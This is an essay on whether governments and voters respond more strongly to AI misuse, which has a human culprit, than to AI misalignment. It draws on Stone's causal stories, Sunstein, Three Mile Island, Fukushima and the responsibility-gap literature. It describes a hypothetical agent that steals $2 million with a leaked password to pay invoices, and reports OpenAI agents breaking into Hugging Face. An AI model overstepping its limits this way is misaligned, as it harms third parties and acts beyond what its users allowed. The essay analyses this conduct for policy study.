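# Political responses to AI misuse and AI misalignment: does it matter whether there is a human culprit?

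## The claim about culprits and how it can be tested

Researchers commonly divide the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system does something harmful that nobody wanted. This distinction helps engineers choose remedies. It also underlies the claim that governments and voters react more strongly to harm that a person intended than to equal harm that no person intended.

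Two invented cases show the difference. In one, a criminal rents an AI agent, a program that can carry out a long task by itself, and tells it to rob a payments company. The agent finds a leaked password, gets in and moves $2 million to an account the criminal controls. In the other, a haulage firm tells the same kind of agent to clear its overdue invoices by Friday. The agent finds the same leaked password and pays the invoices with $2 million taken from the payments company. The payments company loses the same sum in the same way in both cases, but in the second, nobody at the haulage firm or the company that built the agent asked for a theft.

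The robbery is misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause. The invoice case is a misalignment incident, which is harm or rule-breaking by an AI system pursuing a task in a way that neither its developer (the company that built and trained it) nor its user wanted. A culprit is a person or organisation that others can blame and punish for a harm. The robbery has an obvious culprit, but the invoice case has only possible ones, including the haulage firm, the developer and perhaps the payments company that let its password leak.

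Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a similar line, but it counts harm as misalignment only when the AI system "knowingly" causes it against the developer's intent. It classes harm that the system did not foresee as a mistake. Whether the system knew matters for engineering but much less for politics, because a minister who has to comment on the invoice case the next morning will not know what the agent knew.

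### The claim in steps

The claim has four steps, and each could turn out to be false.

1. A human culprit fits the institutions that already exist. Police, prosecutors, sanctions offices and intelligence agencies all work against people and organisations. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out that English speakers use "safety" for things that may be faulty, such as aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attack. Misuse has an attacker, so it belongs to the security agencies from the start. This step fails if authorities deal with an agent's unprompted break-in as readily as they deal with a hacker's.

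2. A human culprit provokes anger. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants preferred to blame the human over the AI even when both had taken the same action. Blame is not yet anger, and anger is not yet a demand on a politician. This step fails if people who learn of the same harm are just as angry when no person intended it, or if their anger passes at full strength to the company behind the machine.

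3. Where no human culprit is in view, people read the event as a bug or as a character. A bug is a matter for engineers. A character, such as the rogue robot of the films or the chatbot with a temper, is a matter for jokes and headlines. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, in a 2026 *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), complains that people often dismiss loss-of-control behaviour in working products as "glitches". This step fails if officials and journalists describe such an event from the outset as somebody's wrongdoing.

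4. Misuse therefore draws the stronger political response, meaning what officials do after an event, from statements and inquiries to enforcement, law and spending. This step fails if misalignment incidents draw as much as misuse that did similar damage.

The conclusion could be true for reasons unrelated to culprits. Misuse might be more frequent, do more damage, or hit more sympathetic victims. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, describes policymakers as increasingly aware of misuse and less aware of misalignment, as the claim would predict. But the primer also offers a simpler explanation. Many of the most worrying examples of misalignment come from staged experiments, and officials may reasonably care more about real harm than simulated harm. A fair test has to compare real events that did similar damage, or hold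 the damage fixed in an experiment. The experiment would have the limitation that volunteers answering a questionnaire may not respond as a legislature would.

Conversely, the psychology may be right and the political conclusion wrong. If people blame the developer for what its system did, a misalignment incident has a culprit after all, and one that is richer and easier to find than most hackers. The security researcher Zdziarski (2026), in *AI Can't Kill Us All Without a Few Idiots*, complains that the industry has so far escaped this blame because a crime by an AI is treated as an industrial accident. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* similarly finds that no criminal offence squarely fitted the conduct of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet Lawfare reported in July 2026 that two members of the US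 Congress unveiled a bill the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for large AI companies.

### Blaming a culprit and blaming AI

The public can judge who is to blame for a harm without judging whether AI made a difference to it, and vice versa. Attribution to a culprit is the judgement that a particular person or organisation is to blame. Attribution to AI is the judgement that AI made a material difference to the harm. In the robbery, the culprit is clear once the police find him, but a defence lawyer could fairly ask whether an ordinary thief with the same leaked password would have managed just as well. In the invoice case, nobody can doubt that AI played a part, since no human took any of the steps, but people will argue about whose fault it was.

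This matters most to anyone who hopes that a warning sign will change policy. A warning sign, which many writers call a warning shot, is an event short of catastrophe that could lead people to act against a larger danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay in favour of halting frontier AI development, lists attribution to AI as one condition for a useful warning and hostility to further AI development as another. It then considers a pandemic that somebody starts with AI help. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and even a pathogen of known origin may carry no trace of the software that helped to design it. The AI company might have a record of the attacker's conversation with its model, but it might also have deleted the record or prefer not to disclose it. A careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored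 services.

Even when AI's role is clear, a human culprit can draw attention away from it, although having a culprit is supposed to make misuse a strong warning about AI. The same essay describes a scenario in which a hostile state uses AI to attack power or water supplies during a wider crisis. The public would be angry with that state, and few people would have energy left to ask how AI companies train their models.

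### How strong a response is, and whom it targets

Five levels are enough to compare responses. The first is attention, where officials make statements and the subject enters debate. The second is inquiry, where they investigate, hold hearings or demand documents. The third is enforcement, where they use existing powers to make arrests, impose sanctions or fines, or order a product withdrawn. The fourth is binding rules, which are new laws or regulations that somebody must obey, so a bill does not count until it passes. The highest is money and institutions, where a government pays for the work year after year and makes an agency responsible for it.

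The order of the levels is approximate, because governments sometimes spend before they legislate, and enforcement can be routine. If detectives arrest the robber in the first invented case, the response reaches the third level without any politician changing their mind. This is a problem for the claim, because existing institutions may be able to deal with a culprit who fits them, and then nobody needs a new law. An event that no existing law covers may leave officials with no arrest to announce and more reason to legislate. Misuse could therefore produce a stronger response than misalignment at the level of enforcement, but an equal or weaker one at the levels above it.

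The strength of a response also doesn't determine whom it targets. After the robbery, a government could pursue the thief, restrict what developers may release, or pay for better security at payments companies. All three might cost the same and involve the same number of officials. But only restricting developers would probably make the invoice case less likely too, unless the better security happened to prevent both.

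### Sleepwalk bias and the ranking of risks

Political responses affect which danger deserves more worry, because a danger tends to shrink when people react to it. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, defines sleepwalk bias as the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they see coming. His examples include Marx's expectation that ruling classes would fail to act to avert revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. He suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it, and because people confuse predictions (what will happen) with warnings (what will happen unless somebody acts).

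This can change which risk ranks higher. If a disaster has probability *p* when nobody reacts, and the reaction removes a share *r* of that probability, the remaining risk is *p*(1 − *r*). Suppose, with invented figures, that catastrophic misuse has a 10% chance if nobody reacts, and that a frightened public and busy police remove 80% of that risk, leaving 2%. Suppose also that catastrophic misalignment has a 6% chance if nobody reacts, but that the weaker reaction to it removes only 30%, leaving 4.2%. Misalignment is then the larger remaining risk.

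It is still unclear how much *r* differs between the two. Schubert names five conditions under which people do sleepwalk: the disaster arrives too fast, it is hard to observe in advance, voters do not find it pressing, conflict and free-riding get in the way, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. He mentions advanced AI as a possible example of a disaster that is hard to observe in advance. The absence of a culprit is not on his list, though it would plausibly affect how pressing voters find the problem. His evidence is also a set of examples rather than a sample. Readers offered the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples, and Schubert answered that his claim was about how often people sleepwalk on average.

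Accepting sleepwalk bias also doesn't commit anyone to the claim about culprits. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, applied Schubert's reasoning to AI and predicted substantial regulation by default, with a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Barnett quotes Schubert's reply to a fictional forecast in which the public soon forgets a series of AI disasters, as it would an oil spill. Only some of the disasters had a malicious person behind them, but Schubert expected alarm at all of them because the harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. If novelty is what frightens people, the invoice case should frighten them more than the robbery. *Warning shots* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, adds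 that politicians may act before any disaster because AI threatens their own lives too, much as governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before they had seen one explode.

The ranking has practical consequences because work against one danger can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals people give them plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably follows instructions will also follow a criminal's. They add that this trade-off is not inevitable in principle. But while it holds in practice, anyone choosing where to put effort needs to know which danger society will address without prompting.

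### Is the split between misuse and misalignment sound?

Several writers on AI risk think the distinction between misuse and misalignment should be dropped. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes Bob, who buys an AI system to plan his business strategy. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway because his business will struggle without it. The systems eventually use all the resources of the universe to keep 21st-century businesses running. This outcome is misuse because Bob knowingly chose it, misalignment because it was the systems' goal but not their makers', and an accident because legislators mistakenly left the decision to people like Bob. Grace regards this as an ordinary way for things to go wrong in an economy.

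In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues that an agent misused by being told to do something harmful by itself then behaves much like an agent that does so unprompted. Developers would need much the same monitoring to catch both. Instead of separating the two cases by asking whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately.

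Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), objects to the political implications of both terms. Krueger argues that "accident", the term earlier paired with "misuse", makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, though almost nobody wants to. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from competition and selfishness, as companies accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large gain to themselves.

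Other AI safety researchers disputed the point about "accident" in their replies to Krueger. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes noted that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also argued that some such distinction is needed because newcomers often assume that talk of AI catastrophe means bad people using AI, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

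Grace and Ngo give good reasons not to use the split as a theory of how disasters happen, but it can still describe how people assign blame. Ngo's two agents differ only in who gave them the first instruction, which may be of little use to an engineer but the first thing a detective or a reporter wants to know. Krueger's complaint assumes that labels affect who gets blamed. His dispute with Shah is therefore about whether people who hear that an AI system did harm by accident excuse the developer or treat it as they treated Boeing, and this can be tested. The answer may depend on what they learn about the developer's precautions. The political scientist Deborah Stone uses the term "causal story" for an account of what caused a problem and who is responsible. People can end such an account by calling the harm an accident, or they can start from the accident and go on to say who was responsible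 for it.

### Cases in between

Most real incidents are less clear-cut than the two thefts. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) drew six mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and checked them against a random set of 200. The table below lists Hoffmann's mechanisms and examples, with a last column added here for the candidates for blame.

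| Mechanism | Who wants the harm | Example | Candidates for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developer and user | Apps for making fake nude pictures of real people | Developer and user |
| AI misuse | User | Forum users cloning celebrities' voices for hateful recordings | User |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attacker | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards | Attacker |
| AI failures | Nobody | A court risk score that wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones | Vendor, courts |
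| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | British officials cancelling visas after software flagged 97% of recorded language tests as suspicious | Testing company, its reviewers, ministers |
| Integration harm | Nobody | A shop's search ranking that favoured products with false claims about vaccines | Unclear |

The invoice case would probably count as an AI failure, alongside biased scores and faulty face recognition, although the agent completed its task and did not malfunction as those systems did. The language tests show that unintended harm can have too many candidates for blame as easily as too few. In that case, software flagged the recordings, two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, and a government acted on the list.

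Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and classifies doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies AI risks by who is accountable for them, has a separate type for the reckless end, "willful indifference", in which creators allow widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. An event can move into that type long after it happened. If a leaked memo showed that the developer in the invoice case had known for months that its agents used stolen passwords, the developer would become a culprit that same day, although the theft itself would be unchanged. Critch and Russell place the "flash crash" of 2010 at the other extreme. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.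 No single company had caused the crash, so a leaked memo could not have made one the culprit.

Counting database entries will not settle which kind of event prompts a political response. The database relies on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents events that grab attention or fit a current debate, which may favour misuse over quieter harms. If editors prefer stories with a villain, that preference is part of what the claim is about, and it has already affected which events the database includes.

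## 1989 to 2007: why harms with a culprit move politics

*Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, Deborah Stone's 1989 article in *Political Science Quarterly*, argued that policymaking depends on stories with a villain. Stone distinguished between conditions and problems. People put up with a condition, such as a drought, because they attribute it to nature or fate. It becomes a political problem once somebody persuades them that human action caused it, since people can presumably stop what they cause.

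A farmer in a drought who learns that a new dam upstream is holding back the river now has someone to sue and something to ask of his representative, even though his field is no drier than it was the day before.

### Four kinds of causal story

Stone sorted causal stories by asking whether somebody deliberately guided the action that led to the harm, and whether they intended its consequences. The table shows the four combinations of answers, with a simple example of each.

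| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional: an arsonist burns down a house | Inadvertent: a school-testing law leads teachers to neglect art and music |
| Unguided action | Mechanical: an official applies a rule to the letter, as its author wished | Accidental: a hurricane floods a town |

The mechanical cell is the least obvious. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes Stone's definition, which covers things with no will of their own that humans have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain consequences. She also included people who carry out somebody else's will automatically, such as officials who never use their own discretion. The harm follows from what someone set up earlier, even though nobody is directing events when it occurs.

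Real events are hard to assign to one cell. The textbook gives Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 as a mechanical case, but nobody meant to frighten people, so by Stone's own two questions it looks inadvertent or accidental. The textbook adds that human error directly caused the alert, while officials shifted part of the explanation from a person to a machine by blaming the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

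Stone expected this sort of manoeuvre. In a later book, quoted in Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015), Stone calls conflicts over causal stories "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". Each side acts as if it is looking for the true cause while trying to get its own version adopted. The winning version also determines who counts as a victim and who has the standing to fix the problem.

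Victims usually try to portray a harm as intentional, while the accused try to portray it as an accident. Either side can fall back on blaming carelessness, since victims can still demand compensation and the accused avoid the charge of intent.

The textbook classes cigarette manufacturers as an intentional cause because they kept selling after they received evidence of harm, though presumably none of them wanted its customers dead. Campaigners and lawyers shifted the story towards intent by showing what the companies knew, and that knowledge largely took the place of malice. Stone saw that statistics help make this shift. Once a company can predict roughly how many people its product will injure, going ahead looks like a deliberate choice to take that risk.

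An accused company can also claim that a harm was intentional, as long as someone else intended it. After gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, campaigners blamed poor maintenance and disabled safety equipment. The company argued that a disgruntled worker had sabotaged the plant, which would have been worse than neglect but would have left Union Carbide less to blame.

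Stone thought that explanations blaming a whole system, with many interacting parts and no central decision, would do badly in politics because there is nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. This seems too strong, since American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares within weeks of the 2010 flash crash, when they had no single firm to blame. But they had authority over the exchanges, and the technical rule was fairly easy to write.

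### Where misuse and misalignment fall

Misuse starts in the intentional cell of Stone's table, because a criminal who rents an AI agent to rob a payments company guides the action and wants the result. The agent fits Stone's description of a mechanical cause, but it carries out the criminal's will, so people can still trace the harm to him.

The haulage firm's agent, which stole money to pay invoices on time, has no such fixed place. The developer can start the story with the agent's decision and call the theft an accident, since nobody directed or wanted it. Stone counted machines that run amok among accidental causes. The payments company can start with the developer's testing and call the theft carelessness, because the developer chose to train and sell the agent without checking whether it would use other people's passwords. A leaked memo showing that the developer knew about the agent's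 habits would turn the story into one of knowing recklessness, close to the one campaigners told about tobacco.

On Stone's theory, misuse has an early political advantage over misalignment, though it may not last. Police and reporters can describe misuse as intentional on the first day. With a misalignment incident, somebody, perhaps a lawyer, a campaigner or a rival company, has to use evidence to move it out of Stone's accidental category. Officials can do this themselves, as US state attorneys general did in a letter to OpenAI about the 2026 break-in by its agents.

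Stone's table reserves guided action for humans, but some people may see an AI agent as having purposes of its own. They could then tell a story of intention with a culprit nobody can fine or imprison. Later experiments found an "outrage deficit", meaning that people felt less moral anger at a wrong done by an algorithm than at the same wrong done by a person. This suggests that an AI culprit is a poor substitute for a human one.

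### Terrorism and climate change

Stone's examples show that people fight over blame, but not how much blame adds to the response. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asked why the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism but had done very little about climate change, when both could be catastrophic.

Sunstein thought cost, the obvious explanation, was insufficient. *Is Kyoto Cheaper than Iraq?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his argument in the *Washington Post* that the Iraq War would soon cost the United States more than the Kyoto Protocol, the international agreement to limit greenhouse gases. Each figure was more than $300 billion. Before the war, the Bush administration had expected to spend about $50 billion on it. President Bush had rejected Kyoto, saying it would do "serious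 harm to the U.S. economy". Americans had therefore accepted a cost for the war that their government called prohibitive for limiting greenhouse gases.

The comparison is less damning than it sounds. Sunstein told the same blog, in *Comparing Kyoto & Iraq*, that he meant only to compare costs and considered Kyoto unjustified on cost-benefit grounds. The war is also an odd measure of spending against terrorism, because Iraq had not carried out the September 11 attacks. But the administration presented Saddam Hussein as part of the same threat, and a large share of the public believed it. This fits Stone's theory rather well, because a causal story can build strong political support for action even when it blames the wrong party.

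Sunstein's own explanation was bounded rationality, meaning that people reason with limited information and rely on shortcuts. In his view, Americans were doing a rough, intuitive cost-benefit analysis. They believed that action against terrorism would bring large benefits soon at a bearable cost, but they expected few benefits soon from action on climate change and so would not pay much for it. Sunstein named four influences on this analysis.

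- The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Everybody could picture the falling towers. Nobody could be sure that climate change had caused any particular storm.
- Probability neglect happens when strong emotion makes people attend to how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, remarked that terrorists show a working knowledge of it, since they can produce public fear far greater than the expected harm.
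- Outrage is moral anger, which attackers provoke and warm weather does not.
- Myopia is giving too little weight to the future. The next attack could come tomorrow, while the worst of the rising seas seemed decades away.

Sunstein linked culprits to outrage in a later newspaper column, HeraldNet's *Why the apathy on climate change?*. People focus on hazards that have an identifiable perpetrator, he wrote, and climate change has "no obvious devils or demons". Terrorism fits a story of "us" against "them", but climate change does not, because countless people contribute to it through decisions such as driving, including the voters who would have to demand action.

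Sunstein gives no figure for how much of the gap the missing perpetrator explains. Outrage is one of four influences, and a perpetrator is one source of outrage. In the column, the missing perpetrator is the second of three psychological obstacles, after availability and before myopia. Sunstein also gives a major role to doubts about the science, companies with money at stake, and the difficulty of getting China and the United States to act together, none of which depends on whether climate change has a perpetrator.

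Sunstein's predictions also suggest that he thought a culprit was helpful but unnecessary. He expected Americans to support serious action on climate change if it became cheap enough, or if new information, perhaps from a salient incident, persuaded them that they had much to gain fairly soon. Neither condition requires a culprit. The column's closest comparison is the thinning of the ozone layer. Companies made the chemicals that caused it, but Sunstein says it won public attention more easily than climate change because people feared skin cancer.

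Terrorism and climate change differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a perpetrator. Terrorism is sudden, present and visible, while climate change is slow, statistical and mostly in the future. If climate change had happened suddenly, the lack of a culprit might have mattered very little.

### Is it the villain or the suddenness?

In a newspaper essay that he reprinted on his blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features. The first is that a human agent is behind the threat. In his view, we are obsessed with one another's intentions because our ancestors depended on working out what other people knew, wanted and planned. The other features are that the threat offends our moral feelings, is immediate, and arrives quickly enough for us to notice the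 change. He thought climate change lacked all four.

To support the point about agency, Gilbert noted that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000. He also suggested that if lightning had caused two airliners to crash into a New York skyscraper, few people would remember the date.

This is a hypothesis, and the essay offers no data for it. Anthrax in the post was also new and strange, while influenza comes every winter, so the comparison has the same problem as Sunstein's. The lightning example is a guess about an event that never happened, and some real accidents are evidence against it. The *Titanic* struck an iceberg in 1912, and within two years governments had agreed an international convention on lifeboats and radio watches. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders and spent trillions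 of dollars responding to a virus without knowing whether a human mistake had released it. Intention may well catch people's attention, but a threat that is close and frightening enough can evidently catch it without any intention behind it.

Political scientists who study disasters often define focusing events, the sudden shocks that push an issue onto the agenda, without mentioning a culprit. Warnement describes the work of John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland on these events. Kingdon attributes much of their power to the concentration of harm in one place, so a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 fatal car accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, and concentrated on a place or community, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. This definition covers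 hurricanes as well as bombings.

Warnement also contrasts hurricanes with earthquakes. Hurricanes tend to be more salient to the public, while the remedies for earthquakes are so technical that discussion often stays among specialists, a situation the political scientist Peter May calls "policies without publics". Neither kind of disaster has a perpetrator, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference. It may owe more to whether ordinary people can understand the remedies.

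The crash of TWA Flight 800 comes closer to separating the effect of a sudden disaster from the effect of suspecting an attacker. The airliner exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, and many officials at first suspected a bomb or a missile. President Clinton appointed a commission on aviation safety and security, and that autumn Congress passed new screening measures. Investigators eventually concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. The harm was the same whatever the cause, but while people suspected an attack, much of the response went into preventing attacks, and new rules on fuel tanks came later.

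According to Birkland, as Warnement summarises him, Flight 800 and the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 had already led officials to debate many of the aviation security measures that the United States adopted after September 11, 2001. Anger at the hijackers no doubt did much to speed up that later response, but so did having proposals already "on the shelf", a factor the villain theory leaves out. Researchers who look only at the latest attack will therefore attribute to it changes that earlier events helped bring about.

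### Anger at a particular wrongdoer

Experiments can hold the harm fixed, which is rarely possible with historical cases. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) compared how people punished identified wrongdoers and equivalent unidentified ones. People punished the identified wrongdoers more, even when they learned nothing meaningful about the person. Participants' self-reported anger statistically accounted for the effect, which is consistent with a particular target provoking stronger feelings than an unspecified one.

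An earlier experiment shows that people can be more willing to help a particular victim even without knowing who that person is. In *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (2003), Small and Loewenstein let participants compensate others who had lost money. Participants were more willing to do so when the losers had already been determined than when they were about to be, even though they had no name, face or life story to respond to.

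The punishment finding supports one link in the argument about culprits, that a definite target provokes anger and anger leads to punishment. It is weaker evidence about malice, because Small and Loewenstein compared one wrongdoer with another and did not compare wrongdoers with accidents. Given their result, an unintended harm could even provoke more anger than a deliberate one if nobody knew who committed the deliberate one. For example, neighbours may feel angrier at a landlord whose bad wiring burned down a house than at an arsonist whom nobody has traced.

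Later research has complicated the result. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, the plan for a further experiment, reports that identifying offenders has sometimes harmed them and sometimes helped them. It proposes that the effect depends on the punisher's role in the original offence. In its recommendation of the study, Peer Community In, a group that organises scientific review, cites research in which people judged perpetrators of sexual harassment more favourably when they were identified. The recommendation also suggests that a litterer may seem more understandable as a person than as an anonymous offender. Companies have no face to attract such sympathy, which might make them easier to stay angry with, but these experiments did not test that.

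### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is a test of whether politics needs a villain, because nobody wanted it to happen. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to one of the plant's reactors stopped. The reactor shut down as intended, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody died that day.

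The response nevertheless reached every level from statements to lasting institutions. President Carter visited the plant within days and appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, fined the operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000. It also delayed new operating licences and ordered changes to training, control rooms and emergency plans across the industry. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine per violation from $5,000 to $100,000. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took over planning for the areas around nuclear plants, and the companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants.

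The accident therefore refutes the strong version of the theory, on which a major response requires somebody who meant harm, but not Stone's version, whose table has a cell for carelessness. The Kemeny commission moved the story towards carelessness. The first explanation was operator error, which would have put the blame on a few men on the night shift. The commission agreed that they had made mistakes, but traced these to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and so to Metropolitan Edison, the reactor's supplier and the NRC. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and the supplier had not passed on a clear warning from one of its own engineers, so calling the event an accident was no longer much of a defence.

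A company can be the culprit, and a regulator can share the blame. Criminal responsibility for the meltdown was harder to establish. Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 1984, but the charge concerned inaccurate leak tests before the accident, and prosecutors did not find an offence that explained the meltdown.

Defending the theory this way weakens it, because almost every industrial disaster involves a company. If any company can count as the culprit once a strong response has occurred, the theory can explain any such response afterwards but can't predict which disasters will provoke one. What happened in 1979 also has other good explanations. Nuclear power was already controversial, an organised movement opposed it, and the NRC could issue orders without waiting for a new law. *Catastrophe and Control* (Roush, 1994) treats Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl as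 moments when large, entrenched technologies went out of control and unsettled politics. On that view, losing control of a technology is frightening whoever is to blame.

Disasters also did not reliably win votes in Congress. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested whether five of them led representatives to support new rules: Three Mile Island, Love Canal (a toxic waste dump in New York State), Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He compared votes on 15 bills proposed immediately after the disasters with the representatives' record on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002 (*Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, 2007). On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to the disasters.

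This is a reason not to assume that attention leads to law, but the disasters may still have had an effect. A disaster may bring an ambitious bill to a vote it would otherwise never have reached, and such a bill gets less support than a modest one would. Much of the change after Three Mile Island also came from the NRC and the industry, without representatives having to vote on it. All five disasters had a company or a government to blame, so the study can't show whether representatives would have cared less without one.

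The earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 come closer to a real test, because the first cause was plainly natural. In Japan, a parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made because the operator and its regulators should have foreseen and prevented it, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. That response fits Stone's argument. But Germany shut eight reactors within months and legislated to close the rest by 2022, although no German company had done anything wrong and the tsunami had happened on the other side of the world. An earlier German government had already planned to abandon nuclear power, so the policy was on the shelf, in Birkland's phrase, and it took a frightening event, but no culprit, to revive it.

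## 2004 to 2026: whom people blame when a machine does harm

Investigators at Three Mile Island and Fukushima could look for people who had known of a danger or should have known. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines which learn would cause some harms for which no such person exists. He held that people are responsible only for what they know about and control. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who is responsible. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house in the usual way, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because no customer expects that.

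A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither half of this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that records what the ground it crosses looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to steer. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to, and the programmer can reply that it acted on data it had gathered on Mars. In another of his examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

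Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But the aircraft's programmers could not predict what it would decide after learning from experience, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, picked its own target. Nobody can punish the aircraft unless it can suffer. Sparrow likened such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to answer for them. Since he thought a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, he concluded that armies should not use these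 weapons. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied that armies can already share out responsibility through the chain of command.

Both arguments are strongest when nobody could foresee even the kind of harm that occurred. No engineer could have predicted that the haulage firm's agent would take $2 million from that payments company to clear its invoices. But an engineer who had watched similar agents in testing might well have expected some of them to use any password they found. Sparrow accepts that negligent designers deserve blame, and Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings. The responsibility gap therefore exists only if the developer took reasonable care, and people usually dispute this after a real incident.

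### The retribution gap

Victims can receive compensation even when nobody was at fault, because a law can make the company pay or an insurance fund can cover the loss. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that compensation does not satisfy the wish to see a guilty party suffer for what happened.

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people want to blame and punish that agent, or whoever is responsible for it.
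2. As robots spread, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
4. But neither the robots nor, in many cases, the people behind them will deserve punishment.
5. If people want to punish somebody and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore open retribution gaps.

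Step 1 is a claim about psychology. Danaher cites evidence that people readily attribute events to an agent, that they will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they base the punishment more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter future offences. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, object that this evidence is mixed and that many findings favour accounts in which punishment serves a social purpose.

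Step 4 is the claim that programmers who neither intended a harm nor recklessly ignored its risk do not deserve punishment for it. Large teams build these systems, so even where some blame remains, each member's share is far smaller than the harm. Punishing the company instead may not satisfy people. Danaher notes that banks paid fines after the 2008 financial crisis, but much of the public still called for the punishment of individual bankers. This suggests that an AI developer may not fully substitute for a human criminal as a target of blame.

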